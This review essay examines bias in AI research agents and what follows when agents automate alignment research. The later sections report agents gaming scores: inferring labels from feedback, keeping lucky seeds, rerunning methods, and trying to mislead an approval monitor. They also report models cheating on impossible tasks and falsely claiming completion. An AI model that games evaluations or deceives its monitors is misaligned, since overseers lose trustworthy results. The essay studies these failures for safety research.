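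An agent can record its evidence faithfully and still run only tests that its hypothesis is likely to pass. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that every claim come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose an error. Reviewers would receive the data and code and have their own agent try to refute the main claim. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, and that with agents this is no longer an excuse.

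To show how easily agents can support opposite conclusions, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods. The results, for an increase of 1 nanomole of vitamin D per litre of blood, were:

| Agent's goal | Change in depression score | 95% interval | p-value |
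|---|---|---|---|
| Find a relationship | −0.0045 | −0.0068 to −0.0023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no relationship | +0.0005 | −0.0050 to +0.0060 | 0.855 |

The conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the second interval includes −0.0045, the effect that the first analysis found. The second analysis was much less precise, with an interval more than twice as wide.

As this example also shows, an agent told to refute a claim can choose analyses as selectively as one told to support it. An imprecise analysis may be enough to make a real effect seem to disappear. To prevent this, both sides could agree beforehand on which tests are precise enough to count and which results would refute the claim.

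Fa and Culjak did not test whether their proposal reduces bias. The closest evidence they cite comes from POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis. In a comparison, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians and took much less time.

To avoid the false positives that come from running many tests, POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which averages at most 1 if there is no effect. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p). POPPER multiplies the e-values as the tests come in, and if there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06 give e-values of about 5, 2.5 and 2.04, whose product is about 25.5. A fourth test with a p-value of 0.5 would lower the product to about 18. The agent therefore has to count every test, including those with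 weak results, and the rule for stopping has to be clear from the start.

The arithmetic does not ensure that the tests are relevant to the hypothesis. In one case, POPPER's agent found a significant genetic association in one type of white blood cell and wrongly took it as support for its hypothesis. POPPER also analyses only existing databases. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments too, and say that an agent's findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

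In the number game, prompts that encouraged reasoning models to try to disprove their hypotheses helped them find the rule, which is some indirect evidence for adversarial testing. But an agent attacking its own claim may still choose weak tests.

### Training agents to test hypotheses

Training could change what an agent does by default, whereas a procedure has to be applied every time. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to choose and run statistical tests. In one example, a few extreme data points create an apparent link between two properties of tumours. GPT-5.4 identified these points but still used a standard linear regression and reported a false discovery. A method that compares only the ranks of the values finds no significant link.

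The researchers trained the models on simulated datasets with known answers, some of which had no real effect. The models first imitated successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised with rewards. If an attempt was in the right format, its reward was

R = 0.9 × exp(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 × c,

where z and z* are the reported and correct p-values converted to Z-statistics (capped at 5), and c is 1 if the decision about significance is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the correct p-value is 0.20 and the model reports 0.04. The Z-statistics are 1.28 and 2.05, so the reward is about 0.42. Reporting 0.20 would earn 1. A significant result therefore earns nothing extra unless it is correct, whereas a scaffold that keeps the best score rewards lucky results.

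The team tested the models on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives a question and a dataset but doesn't name a method. The average success rates over three attempts were:

| Model | Right decision, easy tasks | Right decision, hard tasks | Right decision and close p-value, easy tasks | Right decision and close p-value, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
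| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 51.5% | 41.4% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, after training | 87.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |

After training, a small model performed about as well as GPT-5.4, a much more general model that is no longer among the strongest. The trained model still failed the stricter standard on two thirds of the hard tasks.

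Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its attempts. The comparison used one attempt per task by a smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters. After training, the number of attempts that broke down for operational reasons fell from 185 to 36. Among the rest, the share that met the stricter standard rose only from 52% to 54%, while the share that used the wrong type of test fell from 21% to 7%. The trained model may also have completed harder tasks, which would make its improvement look smaller.

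These results show that training can reduce statistical errors, but not that it reduces bias. P-Bench does not measure whether an agent's errors favour its own hypothesis. Each task also involves a single test, so an agent that does well on P-Bench could still run twenty tests in its own research and report only the best result. Ding and colleagues similarly point out that current agents can compute p-values automatically but lack reliable ways to decide whether a test is appropriate, has enough power and accounts for the number of tests run. One could measure training's effect on bias by giving the trained and untrained models opposing personas and comparing how far each model's findings differ between personas.

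### Costs and evidence compared

Waiting for the next model has the strongest evidence, because the experimenters knew there was no effect to find and could count how many false effects recurred. But few research projects can use that procedure. Preregistration applies more widely and takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible default for new data even though nobody has measured how much it helps agents. The m-value is more useful for data an agent has already seen, provided that someone independent controls the sampling.

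| Procedure | Bias addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration by the agent | P-hacking and post-hoc selection | Three psychology studies, with no comparison without preregistration | About $2 and 17 minutes per study for planning |
| Preregistration for the next model | Tuning prompts until a language model gives the desired result | About 73% of false effects did not recur, mostly small ones | A median wait of about ten days |
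| M-value and Agentic Bootstrap | Selective choice among defensible analyses | 13.5% of human analyses fell in the most extreme 5%; no test of whether it changes behaviour | About $100 per question |
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Ignoring evidence and changing beliefs without it | More recorded belief updates; no evidence of more accurate conclusions | Extra steps in every run |
| Adversarial experiments | One-sided testing | One demonstration with two agents, and indirect support from POPPER | Little for reanalysis, much more for new experiments |
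| Training for hypothesis testing | Wrong choice of statistical test | Correct decisions on hard tasks rose from 51.5% to 65.8%; bias not measured | 8,642 simulated tasks and access to the model's weights |

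## What follows when agents do research on AI alignment?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Companies may rely on its results when they decide whether a new model is safe to release, so a biased result can do much more harm here than in the classifier example. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), compares alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where an error might ruin a training run and the researchers can try again. They may not get another try if the error is in the case for a model's safety.

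Many alignment questions also have no known answer to check results against. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm by giving it a real opportunity. Instead, they test something measurable, such as whether the model is honest in an invented scenario, and then judge what the result implies about real use. An agent's bias could affect that judgment, and no later score would reveal it.

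### An alignment problem with a score

Anthropic began with an alignment problem whose results can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the training of a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

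In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (P_student − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak).

P_weak is the weak model's performance, P_student is the strong model's performance after training on the weak model's labels, and P_ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. For example, if these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

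Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, and the agents shared their findings and code.

The comparison favours the agents, because they had far more working hours and could submit unlimited attempts to a server that returned the PGR on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these submissions in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 may be due to luck.

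Most of the improvement probably isn't specific to the original task, because the best method also worked on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the coding results. The researchers retuned the methods' settings for the new tasks, which could have inflated these scores a little.

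A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved performance by only 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method used had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested on that system. The researchers also tried only one simple way of reading the larger model's preferences, so the trial is weak evidence that the method can't work at that scale. The result does fit their observation that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

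### Shortcuts that the researchers did not predict

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents inferred correct labels from changes in their score. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random starts, kept the model that scored highest by luck and used it to train the next generation, so the lucky gains accumulated over successive rounds.

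Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when the researchers tried to block them, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

Separate test data did not always expose the shortcuts either. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the harder test questions, presumably because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

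### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), included more of these checks. Agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing ways to retrain a small open model.

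Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90%, 60% and 40% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 60%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero.

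Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in writing, and it could not change the description after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the description. The researchers kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents. They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversations.

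| Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that the agents optimised | The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap | Each is the best of about 150 methods |
| Hidden benchmark | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten problems | Some hidden benchmarks come from the same source as the visible ones |
| Petri | The chosen method did better on almost every problem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 both led the conversations and scored them |
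| Models up to 4.7 times larger | The improvement on the hidden benchmark remained | The researchers had picked these methods for their scores on that benchmark |

These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the visible benchmarks alone. In a separate test, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find a method that worked more broadly, so using several benchmarks seems to have helped.

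### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each but could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues point out that this is not a direct comparison. The agents could revise their methods. They also had about 150 attempts per problem, compared with about four human ideas, so the winner's curse inflates the agents' best score more.

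Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. A chart shows agents closing 85% of the deception gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. According to the text, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

The study shows that agents can find good methods when they can easily test many ideas, but not that they have better ideas than people. However, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results, so they may not need much guidance on problems of this kind.

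### The cost that the check let through

The summary also says that the agents improved the models "without degrading capabilities". The web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

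Any one drop could be noise, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance, even though some of the problems share a model. This resembles the mistake of the agents that drew firm negative conclusions from weak tests, except that people wrote this conclusion. The study itself says more carefully that the methods "largely" preserved capabilities.

### Looking for cheating

Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating by reading the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and then reviewing the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported.

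The true number could be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and AI judges often miss faults even with full logs. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. Anthropic warns that future models might not.

In an early test on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The result is promising for a weaker model training a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, so the score is less informative about behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

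Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that existing tools can measure. Agents can't optimise against a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### How careful research could still mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are most concerned about the problems that such benchmarks leave out. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They assume that the research agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and argue that the research could still lead people to release a dangerous model:

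1. Developers need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. It has to show a low risk, and it also has to be accurate.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, so the assessment depends on indirect tests. Someone has to judge how relevant each test is and how the results fit together. These tasks have no clear criteria, and people's judgment of them is systematically flawed.
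3. Agents that learn from human approval will learn to satisfy that flawed judgment. Their remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
4. Even if every paper is sound, the assessment can be wrong if it treats papers that share an assumption as independent evidence.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the error may come to light only after the developers have released a dangerous model.
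6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and no known training method ensures this.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in agents' work than in people's. Agents produce more research than people can review carefully. They may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Eventually, the agents' arguments could become too hard for people to follow.

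The fourth step doesn't require any errors in the individual papers. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring test. A sound test always gives a reassuring result for a model that isn't scheming, and does so half the time for one that is. But each test has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, in which case the result is reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. If the ten assumptions are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.25%. If all ten papers share one assumption, it falls only to about 9%, 36 times as high. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it further.

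Human reviewers share biases, so a second reviewer won't necessarily catch what the first one missed. Agents could make this problem worse because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but it is hard to confirm that it has. Developers could also split a difficult judgment into easier parts, for example by having two AI systems debate it. But some parts would still require difficult judgments, and existing methods for recombining the parts don't properly account for their shared assumptions.

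### How much can people check?

One reply is that much alignment work doesn't depend on such judgments. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because benchmarks, rather than people's opinions, determine whether a method works. Carlsmith extends this argument to experiments without a single score. He distinguishes three kinds of research:

- **"Number go up" research** tries to improve a clear measure, such as PGR.
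- **Normal science** tests explanations against data or checks them mathematically. It requires more judgment, but people have a good record of evaluating it.
- **Conceptual research** relies mainly on thinking and argument, as when someone develops a theory of how AI might become dangerous. People have a much weaker record here.

Carlsmith suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to improve methods for checking the rest of alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce those results. If a method of supervision helps these physicists reach the right answers, it might also help people judge alignment research that they can't fully evaluate.

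He also distinguishes checking the research from checking the process that produced it. If people can't tell whether an argument is right, they can study how the agent behaves on questions with known answers, or use tools that reveal something about its reasoning and motives. This evidence is less reliable if the agent is scheming, because it may behave well only on questions it expects people to check.

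The two positions overlap. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do well on tasks with clear criteria, and Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual. They differ mainly on how much people can learn from questions with known answers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental work will be enough to build AI systems that safely match the best human alignment researchers. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open problem to show that good performance on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

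Readers of an online summary of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* offered two further replies. One reader, who works on testing robots and other physical systems, argued that engineers can measure how many of the important situations a test has covered. Measuring this would make part of the safety assessment checkable, but it wouldn't resolve the problem of shared assumptions.

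The other reader expected people to know that AI-generated research is unreliable and to give it less weight, so the main problem would be weak evidence rather than false confidence. This is plausible, but giving each paper less weight doesn't prevent false confidence when there are many papers. In the example above, if readers assume that each test would reassure them 80% of the time even if the model were scheming, then after ten papers they would put the probability of scheming at about 10%, close to the correct 9%. After fifty, they would put it at about 1 in 70,000, although the correct figure would still be 9%. To avoid this, readers would have to limit the total weight of all papers that could share an assumption, and they may not know which papers those are.

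### Which steps do the experiments support?

The two Anthropic studies support the second step's claim that indirect tests can mislead. In the first study, agents scored well on mathematics and coding with methods that ignored the weak model. But the second study shows that several benchmarks, a hidden test and a separate audit can greatly reduce this problem when the behaviour is measurable.

The evidence on the third step is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but people can detect it, at least when they know the task is impossible. In the first Anthropic study, the researchers also found the shortcuts, even though they had not predicted them. Neither study could count errors that everyone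 missed, and neither tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to find.

Better evidence that AI systems share errors comes from outside alignment research. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 therefore reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

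Two earlier studies, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that more capable models tend to make more similar errors. The second also found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer. If the trend with capability continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

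The Anthropic agents also tended to choose the same methods. In the first study, agents without assigned directions quickly converged on a few ideas. In the second, 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. The agents may have converged on that technique because it worked, but if it has a hidden flaw, nearly all of those methods will have it too. Assigning different directions kept the agents' ideas more varied in the first study, which suggests that people can reduce this problem.

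The last two steps remain untested, because no agent in these studies had to combine a body of research into an overall safety assessment. The researchers could also tolerate mistakes, since most of the models they trained were small and a failed method did little harm. In January 2026, Jan Leike, a co-author of the first study, conceded that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models weren't really superhuman yet (Transformer, *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). The researchers let the agents take shortcuts, then found and corrected them, which would be much more dangerous with a model that could cause serious harm.
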